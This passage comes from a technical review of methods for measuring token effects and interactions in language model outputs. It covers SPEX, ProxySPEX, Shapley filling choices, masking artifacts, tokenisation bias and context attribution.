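Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. The researchers used words as the units for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. They ran the reviews through DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and the questions through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For the questions, they measured the log-probability per token of the answer that the model gave to the unmasked text.

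They checked each method's predictions $\hat f$ on 10,000 new random masks per text and reported

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2}{\sum_S(f(S)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The best formula that gives each unit one fixed score can't capture any interactions, so whatever it misses is a good estimate of their share:

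| Text | $R^2$, one score per unit | Share due to interactions | $R^2$, SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 16% | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 41% | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 71% | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 52% | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 62% | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 47% | 0.63 |

Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20 percent for large inputs (0.71 versus 0.59 for the longest reviews).

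The short texts also show how many units interact at once. For the shortest HotpotQA passages, adding all pairs to the formula raises $R^2$ from 0.38 to 0.63, which still leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Adding triples raises it to 0.77, and adding sets of four raises it to 0.84. For the shortest reviews, pairs are nearly enough, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is probably because a classifier can judge many reviews from single words and short phrases, while a HotpotQA answer may depend on three sentences together.

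The evidence for sparsity is mixed. For the longest reviews, SPEX explained 71 percent of the variance with about 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. The other 29 percent could come from many tiny coefficients or from larger ones that the search missed, and $R^2$ can't distinguish between these. For the longest DROP passages, 45 percent remains unexplained.

The random masks also limit what a high $R^2$ means. They remove about half of the text, so almost every test version of a 1,000-word review lacks between 450 and 550 words. None of the test versions resembles the original with one word deleted. The effect of that deletion is

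$$f(N)-f(N\setminus\{i\})=2\sum_{T\ni i}(-1)^{|T|}F(T),$$

a sum over every set that contains the word. Many coefficients that are too small to affect $R^2$ can add up to a noticeable amount here. Kang and colleagues did run one test closer to the original text, in which they masked only the units that each method ranked as most influential. On long texts, the units that SPEX chose changed the output more than those chosen with single scores.

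The interactions from SPEX also matched human labels in HotpotQA better than two other indices did. These labels mark the sentences that a reader needs to answer the question. In one passage of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences.

In another example, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the reader has to say whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". The statement is true, but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on a single prompt.

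Llama-3.2-3B answered the same puzzle correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 percent. The deletion is more convincing evidence than the scores, and it didn't require a search.

### Using decision trees to save model runs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. They observed that when a set of tokens has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" interact, then "never" and "fails" probably also interact as a pair.

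ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might first split the masked texts by whether "fails" is present and then split one branch by whether "never" is present, so it reaches the pair after splitting on a single word. The method then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

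For 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five units, and ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with roughly a tenth as many. Long texts still need many runs. Butler and colleagues tested 2 to 8 times $n\log_2 n$ runs, where $n$ is the number of units, or 9,216 to 36,864 runs for a text of 512 words. On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO, a regression that gives each unit one score and sets many scores to zero.

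The trees can fail when words interact but smaller subsets of them have no effect. Suppose the output is high when exactly one of two words is present and low otherwise. Neither word has an average effect, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's fit, and the tree will probably miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

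Their direct evidence that real interactions are hierarchical is weaker than it looks. For each of the largest coefficients, they measured the share of its subsets with one token fewer that were also among the largest, and the average was above 80 percent. But a single token's only such subset is the empty set, so it normally counts as fully hierarchical. In the example they use to explain the measure, the score is 7/8 even though one of the two words in the only pair is not among the largest coefficients on its own. They also used only 20 samples of reviews and captioned images, with DistilBERT and an image-text model. The better argument for the assumption is that the trees predict new outputs well, including those of two Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

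Predicting outputs well doesn't guarantee accurate interaction scores, because the scores describe the trees and not the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a correction. Interaction indices are linear, so the index of the model $f$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\phi_S(f)=\phi_S(\hat f)+\phi_S(f-\hat f).$$

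The ProxySHAP method calculates the first part exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the prediction errors. Its exact calculation is also much faster than the one in ProxySPEX, where the running time can quadruple with each additional tree level.

The correction is mainly useful for short inputs. Thies and colleagues show that for Shapley interactions of up to $k$ units in an input of $n$ units, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. With 1,000 words, keeping the variance low would take far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples. They recommend using the correction for fewer than 30 units or when a very large number of runs is possible, and otherwise using the trees alone.

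Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude. This comparison is stricter than one based on $R^2$ because, for most datasets, it measures errors in the interaction scores themselves. Brute force can compute the true scores only for up to 25 units. For larger tables, Thies and colleagues took the true scores from tree-based models, which could favor a tree-based method. They acknowledge this, and they found similar results with other kinds of model. More than half of the datasets are tables rather than texts, so the size of the improvement for prompts is less certain.

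### Small changes to the prompt

SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions within one exact prompt, and the formatting tests in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* suggest that those interactions may not carry over to another prompt. When a formatting change altered a model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 3 to 7 percent kept both their sign and their approximate size.

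To compare 50 open models, the study averages the relative change in each large interaction:

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{\tfrac12(|I|+|I'|)},$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are its values under two prompts. The maximum is 2, which occurs whenever the sign reverses. An interaction that shrinks by half scores 0.67. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.27, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, averaged 1.75. Even a score of 1.27 is as large as if every interaction had shrunk to 22 percent of its size.

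The way the study selects interactions probably inflates these figures. It includes an interaction if it is large under either prompt, and a value that is unusually large under one prompt tends to be smaller under the other. But this affects every model, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models with instruction training and in prompts with worked examples. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The differences were greatest for interactions among few words and small for those among many.

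"Sparse" also means something less convenient here than it does for SPEX, because the few percent of interactions that reproduce a model's outputs can still be a long list. For example, a question with nine words and four one-word options has 16,384 AND and OR interactions, and 3 percent of these is about 490, too many for a person to read.

### Repeated instructions

Methods based on random masks detect mild redundancy easily. In the Lisbon prompt, a quarter of the random versions lack both "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and the pair gets a Fourier coefficient of −0.20, almost as large in magnitude as those of the single words. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in a picture of a dog with a basketball. Parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other because any one of them was enough for the model to recognize a dog.

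Heavy repetition is harder to detect. Suppose a prompt repeats "Answer in French" ten times, each repetition is one unit, and any one of them is enough to make the model answer in French. Only one random mask in 1,024 removes all ten, so this would happen in about 42 of 43,008 runs. If the output is 1 when at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise, all 1,023 coefficients for sets of copies have the same size, 1/1,024. The sparsity assumption therefore fails, even though a single OR interaction would describe the model's behavior perfectly.

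A high $R^2$ would not reveal the problem, because the ten copies contribute a variance of only 0.001, compared with 0.19 for two copies. A formula that ignores the instruction would lose almost no accuracy, even though deleting all ten copies would change every answer. As with other redundant tokens, the analyst has to mask all the copies together, which is easy for exact copies but harder for paraphrases.

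### When single scores are enough

Measuring leave-one-out effects for a 1,000-word text takes 1,001 runs, compared with 43,008 for SPEX. Leave-one-out effects are enough for an editor who wants to cut a single word, but interactions matter when cutting several words at once.

One way to improve single scores is to use more information about each token. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

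$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma D_i).$$

$M_i$ measures how much information flows from token $i$ to the predicted token through the network's attention. $D_i$ is the size of the change in the predicted probabilities when the analyst masks the token, so it is an unsigned leave-one-out effect. $S_i$ comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the output's slope changes with the token's vector. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

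HETA's Hessian term uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to token $i$ itself, although Pramanik and colleagues say the term captures interactions. Interactions between two tokens are in the parts that involve both. If the output were the product $x_1x_2$, it would consist entirely of an interaction, but $S_1$ and $S_2$ would both be zero. HETA therefore measures how curved the output is in each token separately and doesn't score pairs.

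HETA performed better than nine other methods on four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but one of the main results is hard to interpret. Each text in that test was an irrelevant passage followed by one that contained the answer. The score was the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the irrelevant passage. Since the shares sum to 1, the score can't be above 1, yet the paper reports 5.10 for HETA on Llama-3.1-70B and 3.78 for the next best method. These numbers must be on a different scale from the one the paper defines.

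*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) gives stronger support for single scores. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to the prompts of AI agents. The components are planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which asks the model to evaluate its own work. Liu ran each combination on HotpotQA and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The components are whole blocks of instructions rather than tokens, but the question is still whether their effects add up.

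The effect of reflection changed sign between settings:

| Model and task | Tool use alone | With reflection added | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA, one run | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA, mean of ten runs | 0.233 | 0.193 | −0.040 |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA, one run | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 0.220 | 0.330 | +0.110 |

The matching numbers make the reversal between the 8B and 70B models look more certain than it is. Over ten runs, the harm to the smaller model was a little more than half as large, though still statistically significant. The larger model had only one run of 100 questions, and Liu cautions that the two models differ in other ways besides size. The reversal between tasks occurred within the same model, so differences between models can't explain it.

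Despite these reversals, Liu found that a formula with one fixed effect per component explained 92 percent of the variance among the 8B model's 32 average scores on HotpotQA. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised this to 94 percent. But when Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the formula without pair terms had an $R^2$ of 0.87, and the formula with them had 0.75. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive.

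That conclusion is too strong. Tool use alone accounts for much of the fit, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. The larger formula predicts poorly because 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate its 16 numbers, so this doesn't show that the interactions are zero.

Although a single Shapley value per component does not show the reversals, a developer could have chosen a nearly optimal prompt for either task by keeping only the components with positive values. On HotpotQA, these are tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Together they scored 0.220 over ten runs, not significantly different from the best result, 0.233 for tool use alone. On GSM8K, every component except planning has a positive value. Those four together scored 0.420, compared with 0.430 for the best combination and 0.240 for all five.

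### Carrying the results over to current models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The direct tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX on text used DistilBERT and Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters, except for the puzzle given to GPT-4o mini. The prompt-sensitivity study goes up to 72 billion parameters, but only for open models. The newest language model in these studies is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Liu tested on some of the component combinations. Its HotpotQA scores were all between 0.395 and 0.398, so neither the components beyond tool use nor their interactions had a visible effect.

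Interactions can persist in stronger models despite this result, because a score that counts correct answers can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. The interactions in the text itself must remain in some form, since stronger models also have to combine words to understand "not bad". The number of interactions and their stability across similar prompts may change, and the percentages for DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama are a poor guide to either.

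Limited access to a model also restricts which methods can be used. HETA needs the network's internal values, which rules out closed models. SPEX and the tree methods need only outputs, but these must be numbers such as log-probabilities, which not every commercial interface provides. An analyst who sees only text could record 1 if a masked prompt leads to a certain answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each sum in SPEX is an average over 256 outputs, so the randomness of single samples would give it a standard error of up to 0.03. The interaction in "not bad", with a coefficient of 0.175, would be easy to detect. Most coefficients below about 0.03 would be missed unless the analyst paid for many samples of each of the 43,008 prompts.

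## What does skewed training data do to the effect of a token?

Training data are skewed when a token nearly always appears with certain other tokens or with a certain label. A model can learn a spurious association from such data, and the token then has a real effect on the model that it doesn't have on readers or events. Skewed data can also fail to determine how the model responds to combinations of tokens that never occurred in training, and measuring a token's effect often means running the model on those combinations.

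### When an effect on the model is also an effect in the world

A toxicity classifier can penalize the word "Muslim" even though the word itself doesn't offend readers. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a feature's average effect on a model's predictions can be read as an effect in the world. In their example of a misleading result, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. A higher sales figure raises the prediction, but ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

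A feature with a nonzero average effect on a model's predictions is provably a direct cause of the real outcome if four conditions hold. The input must include every relevant variable, and it must not contain any consequences of the outcome. The model's predictions must match the true conditional probabilities. The statistical dependencies in the data must also mirror the causal structure, with none hidden by coincidence. The ice cream model presumably fails to meet these conditions because its input lacks the weather. If the input included the weather and everything else that matters, the sales figure would add no information, so it would have zero effect on an exact model's predictions.

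Whether text meets these conditions depends on where the labels come from. If annotators label a text after reading it, the words are causes of the label. With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion of the film causes both the rating and the words, and that opinion is not in the input. "Terrible" can then have a large effect on a model that predicts ratings, although inserting the word into a finished review wouldn't change how many stars the reviewer gave. Cheng and colleagues call such a feature a proxy and accept it as a substitute for the unobserved cause. That is reasonable for checking whether a model relies on sensible evidence, but not for predicting how an edit to the text would affect the label.

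Features that are neither causes nor proxies can also have an effect when some causes are unobserved. Some of these features are statistically independent of the outcome on their own, so a simple test can exclude them. The test misses others, which Cheng and colleagues describe as rare in their experiments.

Skewed data mainly undermine the theorem's requirement that the model match the true probabilities. With limited data, a model can use "Muslim" as a shortcut instead of learning every insult, even if the annotators consider the word harmless. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only whether a feature is a direct cause, not how large its effect in the world is. The theorem's claim that every direct cause has a nonzero average effect is also not quite right, because opposite effects can cancel when features interact.

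### Two tokens that always occur together

For a combination of tokens that never occurs, the data contain no probability for the model to match. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is absent. In every training text, either both tokens are present and the correct output is 1, or both are absent and the correct output is 0. The model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

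fits these data perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. Here are three of the infinitely many solutions:

| Weights | Neither token | Both tokens | First only | Second only | Effect of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The three models give the same outputs on every text of the kind they were trained on, so more text of that kind would not help to choose between them. Their outputs differ only on texts with only one of the two tokens. The first token has a well-defined effect in each model, but the training data do not determine which of these models training produces, and therefore whether the effect is 1, 0.5 or 2.

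The final weights depend on the starting weights and the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because the two inputs are always equal here, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3). Neural networks normally start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can give the same token different effects.

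In this linear model, one training text with only the first token would determine both weights. If its correct output were 0.8, the weights would have to be 0.8 and 0.2. But a model that allows interactions has a third weight, for the product $x_1x_2$, so its training data must also include a text with only the second token. With more tokens, the number of combinations quickly exceeds what any training set can contain, so a model's output for an unusual masked text is always partly an extrapolation.

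### Marginal and conditional filling

Researchers who compute Shapley values have argued for years about a closely related problem. They need the model's output with some features absent, but most models can't run without a value for every feature. A common solution is to fill in the absent features with values from the data and average the outputs. Marginal filling draws these values from their overall distribution and ignores the features that are present. Conditional filling draws them only from cases that match the features that are present. If $S$ is the set of present features and $x_S$ their values, the two averages are

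$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the absent features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on the model $f=x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and they are 0 and 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the results are:

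| Features present | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the first** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of the second** | **0** | **0.25** |

The outputs differ only when the second feature is present alone. In that case, marginal filling sets $x_1$ to 0 half of the time, while conditional filling always sets it to 1 because $x_2$ is 1.

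Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional filling is wrong for explaining a model, since it gives half of the credit to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the inputs of an algorithm. Two features may be linked in the world, but setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. Applying Pearl's $do$-operator to the inputs therefore gives the marginal average. Conditional filling doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the table of outcomes, not the model, and adding the second feature in the conditional column changes the outcome from 0.5 to 1.

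The main objection to marginal filling is that it can produce impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license. In text, marginal filling would replace "Lisbon" in "Lisbon, Portugal" with words drawn from the whole corpus, producing phrases such as "because, Portugal".

Applying both methods to the three linear models shows what is at stake. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are:

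| Weights | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (2, −1) | 1 and −0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional filling can't distinguish the three models because it runs them only on combinations that occur in the data, where they behave identically. Marginal filling can distinguish them, but only by running them on combinations that never occur in the data, where the starting weights may have determined the output.

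Conditional filling shifts less credit when the skew is weaker. Rozenfeld calculates that, in a linear model of two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, a feature the model ignores receives a Shapley value of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x$, where $x$ is the ignored feature's value and $\beta$ is the other feature's weight. If both features have the same value and the correlation is 0.9, the ignored feature gets 45 percent of the credit.

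Rozenfeld rejects a proposed compromise of using marginal filling to be "true to the model" and conditional filling to be "true to the data". He considers conditional filling fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation, whereas he considers marginal filling's problems, sparse data and poor extrapolation, to be practical. For tokens that never occur apart, the problem is more than practical, since collecting more of the same data would not help. But he is right to prefer marginal filling for finding out what a particular model does with a token, because that requires changing the token without letting the other tokens change with it.

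### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take a third position. They let a change in one feature spread to other features, but only in the direction in which causes operate in the world. The formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big],$$

as it is for Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention changes the features of the real object instead of the inputs to the algorithm.

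In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature but not the season. Marginal filling gives the season no credit, so it explains a day at 13 degrees Celsius the same way in fall and in winter, although that is cool for fall and warm for winter. A causal Shapley value gives the season credit for its indirect effect through the temperature. In another example, a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season but not the temperature. A causal Shapley value gives the temperature no credit, since changing it wouldn't change the season, but conditional filling would give it credit.

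With $f=x_1$ and the input (1, 1), the causal Shapley values depend on why the two features are always equal. If the second feature causes the first, each feature gets 0.25, as with conditional filling. If the first causes the second, or if both have a common cause, the values are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal filling. All three causal structures produce the same data, so the analyst has to know from another source which one is right.

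Using causal Shapley values for text would require knowing how people choose their words. A writer may choose both "Lisbon" and "Portugal" because they have Lisbon in mind. The writer's intention is then a common cause, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. But writers also choose later words to fit earlier ones, which would shift some of the credit for "Portugal" to "Lisbon". Causal Shapley values for text therefore partly reflect how writers choose words, so they are a poor choice for someone who wants to know only how the model responds.

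### Replacements from a language model

A masked language model fills a gap using the surrounding words, which is a kind of conditional filling. In Janzing and colleagues' example, filling in $x_1$ from $x_2$ would always restore the original value, so the measured effect of $x_1$ would be zero even though $x_1$ is the only feature used by the model being explained. This is the extreme case of the shrinkage that Pham and colleagues found for predictable words.

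Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, bring this approach to models that read from left to right. Such a model predicts a token only from the tokens before it, but Bayes' rule makes it possible to take the later ones into account as well. The weight of a candidate $t$ for the gap is

$$B(t)\;\propto\;p(t\mid\text{text before})\;\times\;p(\text{text after}\mid\text{text before},t).$$

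Suppose "Lisbon", "Porto" and "London" are the only candidates for the gap in "Ana grew up in ▢, Portugal". With invented probabilities, "Lisbon" follows "Ana grew up in" with a probability of 0.01, and ", Portugal" follows "Lisbon" with a probability of 0.2. The two probabilities are 0.002 and 0.4 for "Porto", and 0.04 and 0.0001 for "London". Multiplying each pair and scaling the products to sum to 100 percent gives "Lisbon" a weight of 71 percent, "Porto" 29 percent and "London" 0.1 percent. The method would therefore compare "Lisbon" mostly with itself and with another Portuguese city.

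A token's score is the log probability of the response given the original prompt, minus the log of the response's average probability over all fillings with these weights. The average includes the whole vocabulary, so a full calculation requires running the model for every possible token at every position in the prompt.

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Tokens that the rest of the prompt implied mostly had scores near zero. A score near zero could also mean that the model ignores the token, so they measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when only a few candidates are plausible. A score near zero with low entropy suggests that the token was predictable. If the entropy is high, many tokens would have fitted the gap, and the response was about as likely with the average replacement as with the original token. Near-zero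 scores with high entropy were more common in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Shilpika and colleagues attribute this to less complete training.

Conditional filling can also produce unrealistic text. One prompt began with "Passage", which the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits into "Pass" and "age". The model favored "entence" as a replacement for "age", which makes the nonexistent word "Passentence". The original prompt had led to a confused answer, but with "Passentence" the model gave the same coherent answer as with "Sentence".

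### What masking does to the input

Deleting or masking a token is simpler than any of these filling methods, but it can create off-distribution inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that in such a case, replacing the tokens undoubtedly causes the change in that particular model's output. But they worry that people expect the resulting score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when it may partly reflect the random starting weights.

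They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never appears in the sentiment data. Suppose one trained copy of the model gives the mask symbol a positive score of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. A word that both copies score at 0.5 would have an effect of +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

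Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each and removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random. They treated accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the resulting texts were to the model. Removing words also removes information, but each method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy between methods must come from how the words were removed.

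Using the mask symbol and blocking the network's attention to the removed words worked best. Replacing a word's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask symbol, and cutting words out of the text was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with a masked language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. Invented words can also change a sentence's meaning, so this last result may not mean that the filled texts looked strange to the classifier.

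As a remedy, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary texts and copies with at least half of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points but raised it on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement methods they tested.

The training also changed the effects of removing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best search method looked for the words whose removal would lower the classifier's confidence the most. Removing them lowered it by an average of 73 points in ordinary classifiers but only 48 points in the specially trained ones. The 25-point difference isn't all damage from masking, because the special training also teaches a classifier to guess the label from whatever words remain. Still, the difference shows how strongly a score can depend on whether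 the model was trained on incomplete texts.

Researchers still disagree about what should replace a token when measuring its effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims that a mask token removes a word's meaning without off-distribution artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this depends on how the model was trained. The diffusion language model it describes learns by predicting masked tokens at every position, so it learns to treat the mask token as missing information. Models trained to continue text from left to right have no such token, and the paper considers zero vectors and padding tokens off-distribution for them. This position is more convincing, because a token can't reliably represent missing information if the model never learned to treat it that way. Analysts usually can't retrain a large model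 with another random seed to check an effect, but they can repeat the measurement with several replacements and distrust any effect that changes sign.

### The effect of the vocabulary

Even the division of text into tokens depends on which characters occur together in the data. A common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token. Otherwise, it might read it as "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* estimates how much having a string like "hello" in the vocabulary changes the probability that a trained model gives to the same characters.

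Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would not answer the question, because the words inside are more frequent. The study uses a natural experiment instead. The algorithm produces a ranked list of candidates, and the chosen vocabulary size, for example 32,000, cuts the list at an arbitrary point. Candidates just before and just after the cutoff are very similar, but only those before it become tokens. In a regression discontinuity design, the analyst fits

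$$Y=g(\text{rank})+\psi\,W,$$

where $Y$ is the average log-probability of the characters, $g$ is a smooth trend, and $W$ is 1 for candidates in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The effect $\psi$ is the jump at the cutoff. The design assumes that without the cutoff there would be no jump.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 on the side of the cutoff where strings were single tokens and −10.60 on the other. This difference of 2.88 means that being a single token made the same characters roughly 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were stable as long as the comparison included at least 1,000 candidates on each side.

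A perfect model would show no such effect, since the characters are the same either way. Yet the effect grew during most of training in the small models and did not shrink in the largest ones. It was about the same with 340 million parameters as with 850 million, so it may persist in larger models, although all the models tested were tiny by current standards. The estimate applies to candidates near the cutoff and comes mostly from English text.

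The vocabulary can distort comparisons between the effects of tokens in a prompt. If splitting an answer into two tokens makes it 17 times less probable under every prompt, a prompt token that would otherwise raise the answer's probability by 0.17 raises it by only 0.01. The token's effect on the answer's log-probability stays the same because the factor of 17 cancels out.

### When the model already knows the answer

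Training also stores facts in a model's weights, which can make the same facts in a prompt redundant. This is like the Lisbon prompt, except that the second copy of the information is in the weights, where the analyst can't mask it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage stating that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model can give that answer without the passage, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

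To control what the models had learned, one study further trained three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity documents and kept a copy of each without this training. The study used prompts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained three passages from those documents and three from documents outside the additional training. Four methods scored the passages. TracLLM and AttriBoT rely on leave-one-out effects, ContextCite fits a formula with one score per passage to randomly masked prompts, and TokenShapley uses Shapley values.

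The additional training changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between a model's rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest value is hardly better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact. That requirement makes sense for citations but not for causal effects. Once the fact is in the weights, removing the passage matters less, so a correct leave-one-out effect should fall. In their tests of whether the top-ranked passages were necessary and sufficient for correct answers, TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine settings, but its rankings were among the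 least stable.

Their other test is harder to dismiss. They checked whether they could use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents, assuming that removing a passage has little effect if the model already knows its content. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The six passages all concern the same question, so they may also repeat each other. A low score can therefore mean that the model already knows the fact, that another passage contains it, or that it is irrelevant.

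Altering the passage instead of removing it can help distinguish these cases. If the passage about the programming library is edited to state that the command doesn't work, and the model changes its answer, the model does use the passage, even though deleting it had no visible effect.

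## Can token effects be estimated from existing or rewritten texts?

An analyst can estimate a token's effect from existing texts or from texts a language model has rewritten, but both approaches need assumptions that swapping a single token does not. Existing texts must include similar contexts with and without the token. Rewritten texts must differ from the originals only in what the analyst asked the model to change, or any other differences must cancel out.

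Analysts can't always swap a single token. If the outcome is a human reaction, they can't observe the same reader's reaction to both versions. An analyst studying politeness may have no single token to swap, since turning "Fix this now" into a polite request means rewriting the sentence. An analyst may also have only a log of past prompts and answers, without access to the model that produced them. Many researchers therefore study properties of whole texts, using the same arithmetic as for a token.

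### Weights and overlap

Weighting removes the bias of a plain comparison by making each kind of context equally common among texts with and without the token. If a token appears in a certain context with probability $p$, each text in that context gets a weight of $1/p$ if it contains the token and $1/(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A text with the token therefore has a weight of 2 if $p=0.5$ and 100 if $p=0.01$.

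Large weights make the estimate depend on very few texts. Suppose a collection has 900 film reviews and 100 complaints about a bank, and "superb" appears in half of the reviews and 1 percent of the complaints. The 450 reviews with the word get a weight of 2 each, and the single complaint with the word gets a weight of 100 because it has to stand for all the complaints. If that complaint's score is 0.5 too high, the estimated effect rises by 0.05, 50 times as much as it would from the same error in a review. By chance, about 37 percent of such collections would contain no complaint with the word, and the data would then give no information about its effect in complaints.

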